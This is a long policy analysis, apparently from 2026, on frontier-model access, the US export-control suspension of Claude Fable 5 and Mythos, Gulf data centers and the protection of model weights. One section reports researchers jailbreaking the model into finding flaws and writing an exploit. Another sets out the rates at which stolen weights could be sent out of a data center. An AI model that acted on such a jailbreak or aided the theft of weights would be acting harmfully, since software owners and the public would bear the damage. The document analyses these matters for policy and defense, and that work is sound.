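The prices of 2026 do not fit that prediction well. In April, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By September, Mythos 5.1, a newer and better model, cost 60% less, at $10 and $50. But a task can still cost more when tokens are cheaper. If a newer agent takes on harder work and writes three million tokens where the older one wrote one million, the output costs $150 instead of $125. Cheaper tokens can also attract so many new users that chips remain scarce.

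More hardware might reduce prices further. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that as Anthropic gets more of the newest Nvidia and Google chips, Mythos tokens might cost only twice as much as tokens for its older Opus 4 by the end of 2026. This is a guess based on an assumed size for the model, but it illustrates how a delay in construction could keep prices high for everyone, including customers abroad. A lower price would not have helped a European bank in April, though, because Anthropic would not yet sell it access to Mythos.

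### Whether slightly older models are good enough

Many governments outside the United States expect to manage with models a little behind the frontier. A tax office sorting letters or a company translating manuals does not need the best model. A country can also run an open-weights model on its own chips, where no foreign company or government can switch it off.

The gap is also often small. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. In early 2026, the best open-weight models lagged by only four months.

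Leicht answers that the followers may not keep up, because frontier compute is becoming too expensive for them and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open models. The reports from November that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind give some support to the first reason. The second looks doubtful, since Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July.

His stronger answer is that in some fields, whether a model is good enough depends on the opponent's model. Suppose an attacker's model can find 100 flaws in a bank's software, and the bank's model finds and repairs 80 of them. The attacker can still use 20. A year later, both have better models. The attacker's model now finds 200 flaws and the bank repairs 170, which leaves 30 open even though the bank's model has improved greatly. Leicht expects similar contests in financial trading and in services that companies sell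 on a large scale. Even a two-month lag, about as long as Japan waited for Mythos, could then add up to a large disadvantage.

This is convincing for trading, where a competitor can legally use the better model from the first day, but in cybersecurity the restriction also keeps the model away from most attackers. A foreign bank can therefore get Mythos later than JPMorganChase, as long as it has time to repair its software before criminals get a similar model. By Anthropic's estimate, Japan's banks had at least six months for this in June, whereas ENISA had as little as three when it finally began testing in September. The argument is less reassuring about governments, because American agencies had the model from the start, and Leicht mentions early press reports that the NSA might already have used it to attack foreign targets.

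Foreign users also benefit from repairs that others make. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a hospital in Germany can install the update without having used Mythos. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. But nobody else will search the software that a bank or ministry has written for itself, so the wait does the most harm to countries with a lot of such software.

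### How a fixed capacity is shared

An example with invented numbers shows when faster construction would help foreign customers. A developer has 100 units of inference capacity. The American government wants 20, domestic companies want 70 and foreign customers want 60, so total demand is 150. The developer serves the government first, then domestic companies, and gives foreign customers the remaining 10.

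| Situation | Government | Domestic companies | Foreign customers | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 units | 20 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 200 units, domestic demand doubles | 20 | 140 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 units, foreigners excluded | 20 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| 200 units, foreigners excluded | 20 | 70 | 0 | 110 |

With 100 units, foreign customers get a sixth of what they want. Doubling the capacity gives them everything they asked for and changes nothing for the government and domestic companies, which already had enough. If capacity instead fell by 10%, to 90 units, foreign customers would lose all their access, while Americans would lose none. This is the strongest argument for Leicht's view that people who worry about access should want more data centers.

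The gain is smaller if domestic demand grows too. If American companies want 140 units instead of 70, foreign customers get 40 of the 200 units. If American companies want 180, foreign customers get nothing, even though capacity has doubled. New construction helps the customers served last only if it adds more capacity than the growth in demand from those served before them.

If a security rule excludes foreigners, they get nothing whether there are 100 units or 200. With 200, the developer has 110 unused units, which it could use to train its next model. If it did, faster construction would increase the risk that the safety side fears without improving access abroad.

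Real developers do not follow such a strict order, and a rule can admit some foreigners, as Anthropic's did in June. If the rule admits only enough vetted foreign customers to use 5 units, foreigners get 5 units whether the developer has 100 or 200. Spare capacity might still help them indirectly, because a company with 110 idle units loses more revenue from the rule and has more reason to lobby against it. But the extra chips could not serve anyone abroad until the rule changed.

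## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, although the White House objected when the company wanted to add more users. On June 12, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone, including Americans, until July 1.

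### From the order to the return

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted organizations. It applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company complied the same evening. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) describes a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute and got its last reply just before 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

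On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

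Only American organizations regained access to Mythos on June 26, and foreign users had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that after the controls ended, the company was still working with the government on access for its other partners, American and foreign. Officials therefore kept some influence over who got Mythos without a formal order.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

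The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. The researchers had used a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, to get Fable to identify several software flaws. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

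Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). There may also have been a more specific worry that a group linked to China could reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes this to anonymous sources.

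Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor. When it later gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a law with clear procedures and technical standards.

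Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the way the dispute ended supports its account. The government let Fable return after Anthropic had trained a filter against this one technique. Such a filter would have done little to fix a broadly unsafe model. Anthropic also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's AI center found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

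Politics may also have played a part. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. If the dispute influenced the decision, foreign customers lost access to Fable partly because of a conflict between an American company and its own government.

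### How export law came to cover a chatbot

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to get a license for certain exports. The department can send one without first seeking public comment, and it had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. It cited two powers in its letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used them to require a license to serve any foreigner in the world, including civilians in countries such as Canada, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

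The order also had to treat the use of a model as an export. American law counts the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a Fable user receives only answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring such remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought the department did not yet have this power.

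Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to access to the technology, because foreign developers can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. Engineers can reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, though this is slow and difficult. Yet the rules do not treat a company's giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the chance of laborious copying should matter more for a model's answers.

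This is a strong argument, but it did not help anyone in June. Anthropic had to comply at once. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Little inside the government could slow the order down either. Kessler testified that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. In a June 18 letter, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a review that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

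Americans lost access because the rule concerned nationality, and a developer can usually see only which country a request comes from, not the user's citizenship. Blocking every address outside the United States would have cut off Americans abroad but not a Canadian student in Texas. Business customers are even harder to sort, because a company may connect Fable to a tool that its whole staff uses or to an agent that works automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, warns that the controls could cover foreign employees who reached the model indirectly in this way. Anthropic would have had to trust each customer to check its own staff, and the order left no time to arrange that.

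A nationality rule was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and a German hospital might have used Fable to protect its systems. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to review the most capable models and no remedies proportionate to the problems it finds. It therefore used export law, which can keep a model from foreigners but was never meant to determine whether the model is safe to sell.

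### What changed when Fable came back

Fable was somewhat less useful after its return. The new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days about this and about blocked biology questions.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had to promise to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, which leaves less for customers. These terms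 are between the company and the US government, so an ally that relies on Fable has no say in whether the controls return.

### The executive order on early access

Ten days before the cut-off, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers show new models to the government before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the head of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose together. The government would therefore get access before even a limited release such as Project Glasswing. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details. The order does not mention allied governments, which would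 get early access only if the developer and American officials picked them.

This review is voluntary, though some early news reports called it compulsory. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement for new models. Commerce still imposed one on Anthropic, which it could do because the order did not change the department's powers under export law.

In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure. By then, OpenAI had let the government preview GPT-5.6 and had limited its first release at officials' request. Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." A developer may legally refuse to give the government early access, but the June suspension is a good reason to grant it. Cooperation does not guarantee that a model will stay available.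 Fable was suspended even though Anthropic had spent weeks testing its safeguards with the government before the launch.

The order still appears to be in force in December 2026. Kessler treated it as the current framework in July, and Klare did the same in September in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29 is also voluntary. It concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

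### How allied governments and companies reacted

Within a day, politicians across Europe called for their own AI. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can "unplug" infrastructure that runs on models and computing power his country does not control. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain's weakness on high energy costs and an emphasis on safety over opportunity. Cheaper power and looser rules might help Britain develop its own models over several years, but they would not have kept Fable running there in June. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option."

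On June 16, four days after the order, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the civil service would get a tool based on models from Mistral, a French developer. He added that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American supplier of data analysis software. According to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, Palantir replied that its contract, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still fully in effect. France can hardly have chosen both suppliers in four days, so it was probably announcing plans it already had. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also changed vendors.

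The larger programs also predated the suspension, though it gave their supporters a good example. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud computing earlier in June, and that Canada had a new national AI strategy that promised more control over its own technology. In 2026, some 46 governments were already funding about 135 projects to build AI under national control, according to Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*.

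Companies could react faster by adding a second supplier. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported "huge" interest from new customers. Florian Douetteau, the head of the French company Dataiku, said that no reasonable business could still rely on a single model from another country. But a second supplier gives little protection if it is also American, because Commerce could send it the same kind of letter.

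Allied institutions did not give up American frontier models. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kerry still thinks the suspension will make it harder for American companies to sell AI abroad. He compares the suspension to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while he was acting commerce secretary. European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed the leaks, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending data to the United States.

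### Whether data centers on allied soil would help

More data centers would not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic had enough compute to run Fable on the afternoon of June 12, and it still had the same chips that night, when nobody could use the model. Restoring access required negotiations, a new filter and a letter from Lutnick. Leicht was right to warn that American policy could restrict access, but his remedy of building more data centers does not directly address that cause.

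Someone who favors building could reply that the location of data centers matters even if their number does not. If Germany and Japan hosted a large part of the capacity that American developers need, the US government might hesitate to cut off the two countries' access to AI, because they could withhold that capacity in return.

Hosting Fable abroad would not by itself have exempted it from the order, which covered transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. Anthropic would have needed a license even to serve a German customer from a data center in Frankfurt. The reply therefore depends on what the host country could do after the order, such as cutting off the site's electricity or taking it over.

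A ban on foreigners weakens that threat because it frees the chips they were using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of capacity, of which Americans use 70 and foreigners use 30, and that 20 of the 100 units are in allied countries. If Washington bars all foreigners and the allies shut down their 20 units, the developer still has 80, more than Americans need. The allies can cause a shortage in the United States only if they host more capacity than foreigners were using, in this case more than 30 units. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China, so the remaining countries would have to act together to counter a ban on all foreigners. Carney has proposed such a coalition, in which Britain, Canada, European countries, Japan and South Korea would share compute and use their companies' place in the technology supply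 chain as leverage.

Hosting data centers in allied countries might do more to shorten a ban than to prevent one. A ban could cost the developer more if it had to leave expensive sites idle, but the government issued the June order even though it took a model away from what Anthropic described as hundreds of millions of people and threatened a share sale that could have valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. Commerce can also send such a letter without the approval of the State Department, which would be the most likely to consider an ally's response. The losses may still have affected how long the ban lasted. Rozenshtein thought that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI. The Next Web notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of foreign competitors, though no official confirmed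 this.

A future ban could also have fewer drawbacks for the US government. In June, Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, and foreigners benefited because American customers had lost the model too and wanted it back. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the government can cut off foreigners alone, and much of the domestic pressure to reverse the decision will disappear. Retaliation by host countries would then be one of the few remaining deterrents, so data centers in allied countries would matter more than they would have in June.

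Data centers are more dependable if the host country or its companies own them. They can run Mistral's models or open-weights ones, which the US government cannot switch off, even if most of the chips inside are American. These models are usually some months behind the frontier, but Anthropic's customers also had to use an older model in June. A country that wants this backup has to build it in advance, since a large data center takes years to build and Anthropic switched Fable off in less than five hours.

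## American data centers in the Gulf states

When the US government suspended Fable in June 2026, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was already building one of the largest AI data center projects outside the United States. American companies supply its chips and models. The UAE's authoritarian government can approve sites without a local vote. The project is a good test of fast construction abroad, and it raises safety objections about where companies build data centers and how hastily.

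### The terms of the Stargate UAE deal

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the plan in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. The Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus and runs it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the compute, and the two governments promised to check who the customers are.

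A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. OpenAI's partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Their joint press release said OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster, using Nvidia's GB300 systems. Each 72-chip rack draws over 100 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts can power fewer than 2,000 racks, or 144,000 chips.

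In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The deal helps pay for construction in both countries, which gives people who object to the speed of the buildout two reasons to oppose it.

The benefit to the UAE's residents is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the whole population would receive subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI's announcement says only that the UAE will be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and promises no particular amount of compute or early access to new models. The deal also would not have kept Fable running in Abu Dhabi in June, because the American order covered foreigners wherever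 the chips were.

The first two buildings, which will hold the initial 200 megawatts, were finished by early December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported on December 9 that G42's data center subsidiary had begun commissioning, which tests power, cooling and other equipment before normal operation. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centers and is looking for an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

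### Speed, energy and nearby customers

The UAE has built quickly, though not much faster than the United States. Almost 19 months passed between the unveiling and the completion of the first buildings, and commissioning will add to that. By the Carnegie estimates, a typical large project takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. The comparison is rough because those estimates start from a project's approval rather than its unveiling. The UAE kept to this pace during a war in which Iran attacked it.

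The UAE site's first gigawatt should cost $30 billion, only slightly less than the figure of about $32 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Energy and politics are better reasons to build there, because American grids are short of power and many states may restrict data centers. But the UAE's energy is limited too. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand.

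As long as chip production is the tightest bottleneck, chips installed in Abu Dhabi mostly reduce the supply available to places like Texas. If American power or permits become the main limit, Gulf data centers will be able to use chips that American builders cannot install. That would be good for access to AI, but it would undo part of any slowdown that safety advocates achieved in the United States. The export clause in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would block these shipments, whereas a construction halt by a few American states would send more chips to the Gulf.

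Supporters also say the campus can serve nearly half of the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of it. The Commerce Department advertises "latency-friendly services", meaning short delays. This proximity is a weak argument for most uses of AI, because distance hardly affects them. Customers in India or Kenya mainly need a share of the capacity, and the American cloud companies decide whether they get one and at what price.

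### What it takes to protect model weights

A site that runs a model for customers needs a copy of the model's weights. Thieves who took the weights could run the model if they had enough chips and knew its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could also remove a model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. A Chinese developer that now trails by four to nine months could catch up immediately by using stolen weights.

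Keeping the most dangerous versions in the United States would not be enough. Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so someone who stole Fable's weights would probably gain most of the abilities Anthropic withheld.

RAND (2024), an American research organization, defined five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The lowest two consist of basic measures and good industry practice. The upper three are for more serious attackers:

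| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | Guarded or locked data centers; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption that protects the weights during use | 4 |
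| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

The limit on outgoing data would slow theft because the weights are so large. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, as Kimi K3 does, and each takes up one byte. A thief could send all 2.8 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection in under 40 minutes. If hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the theft would take 32 days, giving guards much more time to notice. The site could still send about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

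RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, who work with security staff from AI companies and governments, want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), they drafted the requirements that take longest to meet, starting with buildings and hardware because companies cannot retrofit these "on short notice".

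In a data center designed to protect model weights, the weights sit inside a shell with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling, and normally no windows. Shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the chips are doing, and special power equipment keeps an eavesdropper from learning the same thing from the power line. Every cable and cooling pipe has to pass through the shell without weakening it. To add these protections after construction, a company would have to open walls and reroute pipes around the racks, and it would lose revenue while the chips were off.

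The chips are even harder to change than the building. They should keep a model's weights unreadable to the rest of the computer and to anyone who tampers with the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, still relies on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers' security assumptions exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to design, so a customer has to request them long before ordering the chips.

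An SL5 network also has no outside connections. This suits a company that uses models internally for AI research, which is the main case the draft covers, but it rules out selling answers over the internet to customers around the world. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a possible compromise by proposing purpose-built sites that divide the system into strictly separate parts and use devices that let data flow in only one direction. According to the report, companies can build these sites today with proven technology, but it recommends them for national security and emergency response, not as ordinary commercial data centers.

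### Theft from a site in Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. A government in this position can get into the data center without breaking in, by pressuring its guards or sending in officials under local law. Fences and guards are therefore little protection against the host government, and a developer has to rely on the protections built into the chips, which manufacturers do not promise will withstand physical attacks.

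Supporters can reply that American sites also have serious weaknesses. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation that found all the new American AI data centers were open to Chinese spying. That investigation, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), covers risks from hardware suppliers and staff as well as break-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also expresses doubt that data centers could withstand the most capable attackers, though it reports that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025. But RAND counts at least one earlier case in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

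This reply shows that moving a data center to Texas would not make it secure. But the American government can investigate and punish a theft in Texas, whereas in Abu Dhabi it would have to rely on a government that might itself be the thief. The objection still has force, at least for models whose theft would be a disaster.

Slower construction would help only if the builders used the time to change the design. The first two buildings were already under construction when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026, and another year of work on the old plans would have produced the same buildings. Stricter conditions would address the problem more directly. For example, OpenAI could agree not to load a new model's weights until independent inspectors had approved the site. The published terms mostly concern the diversion of technology and the identity of customers, so they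 would not stop someone from copying a legitimate customer's weights.

Inspectors would first need a security standard to measure the site against. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy institute's study that consulted 21 experts, found that none existed specifically for AI data centers. It recommends one that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in stages. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* examines which work should go to which country, and under what conditions. A developer might run older models in Abu Dhabi and keep its newest ones in better-protected sites for a few months. Gulf users could still reach the newest models over the internet, so they would lose little as long as the other sites had enough capacity.

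Some of these conditions would slow construction, because a shielded building takes more planning than an ordinary one. But the delay would affect particular sites and end when they met the standard. Unlike a general slowdown, it would also give builders a reason to improve security.

### The March 2026 attacks

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

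The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. AWS divides a region into zones, which are separate data centers that back each other up. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this backup failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. In the UAE, two of the three zones went offline.

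In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS is replacing the equipment but gave no date for restoring full service.

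Iran said it had attacked Amazon because the company supports the American military. The military uses AWS for some work, including running Claude for intelligence, but nobody has shown that the strikes affected that work. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

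An AI data center is a fairly easy target. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that an attacker can take one offline by destroying some of its chillers, the outdoor machines that cool the water. A strike would reduce computing capacity but would not destroy the model, because its developer has copies of the weights elsewhere. Losing 200 megawatts would hardly affect global capacity, since American data centers alone may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. If all 5 gigawatts were lost during a shortage, customers on several continents would have to compete for the remaining capacity.

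The UAE is revising its plans, six people told Reuters in September. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. They had not settled on a new plan, and Reuters could not find out what it would cost. G42 said work was going ahead as planned.

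Slower construction has an advantage here. The first phase will stay beside the air base, with some extra protection, because work there was already under way, but builders can still move the other 4 gigawatts. If the UAE had built all 5 gigawatts at once, the whole campus would have been in a place that Iran had publicly threatened. Building in stages, with a security review before each stage, would keep most of this advantage without a general slowdown.

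Spreading the sites out makes model weights harder to protect, because each new location needs its own guards and secure rooms. It would also make the network less suitable for large training runs, though not for serving customers, so people who fear more dangerous models might prefer the new plan.

Drones may threaten data centers anywhere, as supporters of Gulf construction can also point out, and Winter-Levy expects such attacks to spread beyond the Middle East. But a site within easy range of a country that has just attacked its neighbors' data centers faces a higher risk than one in Norway. A slower schedule or better locks would not reduce that risk, which would require air defense, dispersal or building in another country.

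### Surveillance, access for China and the host's leverage

Some people fear that Emirati security agencies will use the compute to watch residents and foreign critics. American cloud companies can refuse such customers, and the deal requires checks on who uses the chips, but knowing who a customer is does not show what they use the chips for. The government is also an intended user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first phase would have enough capacity to connect every government agency in the UAE to the most advanced models.

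Building more slowly would not prevent this use. An agency can sort intercepted messages or match faces with an open-weights model on a few chips of its own, so it does not need a gigawatt. The cloud companies could ban such work in their contracts, keep records of large government accounts and let outside auditors inspect them. These measures might prevent American companies from taking part in repression, but they could not end surveillance that the UAE carries out with other tools.

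The objection about China is that its developers could obtain the chips or use their computing power remotely. Large-scale smuggling of chips out of the campus would be hard to hide because an inspector can count racks. Chinese developers could gain more by renting compute through a front company. Such access can be very useful to them, as Moonshot expects that losing its overseas compute would at least double the time between its major releases. Customer checks address this risk if someone outside G42 verifies them. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China also helps, though outsiders will find it hard to confirm that the UAE is keeping it.

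Chinese equipment can also be a risk inside a data center. According to the national security publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department drafted limits on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing. The United States can hardly expect the UAE to accept a rule that data centers in the United States do not have to follow, and it has fewer ways to enforce such a rule abroad.

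In a dispute, the host could also threaten to cut off the site's electricity or seize its chips, as American allies might do with data centers on their own soil. The threat would be weak at 200 megawatts, which is no more than about 1% of what American data centers may need in late 2027. The full campus would equal 17 to 25% of that figure, enough to make an American government hesitate. The UAE's investment in Stargate's American sites may give it further influence. RAND recommends that developers vet their investors at SL4 for this reason.

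Limiting the size of Gulf data centers would help, whether through slower construction or a license condition. The United States could keep the Gulf's share of any one developer's capacity small enough that the developer could manage without it. Developers could also keep the decryption keys for the model weights outside the UAE, so that a government that seized the site would get the chips but no working model. This would require hardware that can protect the weights from anyone with physical control of it, which current chips cannot fully do.

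### The argument that refusal helps China

The usual answer to all these objections is that Gulf states will buy from China if the United States turns them away. Baker Institute (2025), a policy institute in Texas, makes this argument about overseas data centers in general. It warns of a repeat of the contest over 5G mobile networks, when Chinese suppliers gained market share abroad, and recommends that the United States and its allies finance data centers together with the power plants for them. Its main evidence comes from Southeast Asia, where companies linked to China may be able to influence the grids and 147 power plants.

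The UAE has plenty of money and energy but lacks advanced chips, and China is short of them too. In the next year or two, Chinese companies could hardly fill a 5-gigawatt campus there without taking chips from their own developers, which would slow Chinese model development. If the United States refused to supply chips now, the UAE would more likely end up with a smaller data center than with a Chinese one of the same size.

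The argument becomes stronger as Chinese chip production grows. If the United States had refused, it would also have lost the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China, and Gulf companies might have adopted Chinese open-weights models, which are already the best of their kind. A complete ban could therefore lead to data centers that American safety rules could not influence.

Instead of banning the campus or keeping the present terms, the American government could set stricter security conditions. The UAE gave up its Chinese AI partners to get American chips, which suggests that it would have accepted such conditions. Humain could not easily draw American companies to Saudi Arabia with looser terms, because Washington decides on chip exports to both countries. Nvidia still has to deliver most of the chips for the campus, so the American government can ask for inspections and better-protected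 buildings before each new shipment. Its bargaining power will decline once the chips are in place or China can offer a comparable supply.

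## Slow construction in Europe, and data centers offered in exchange for access

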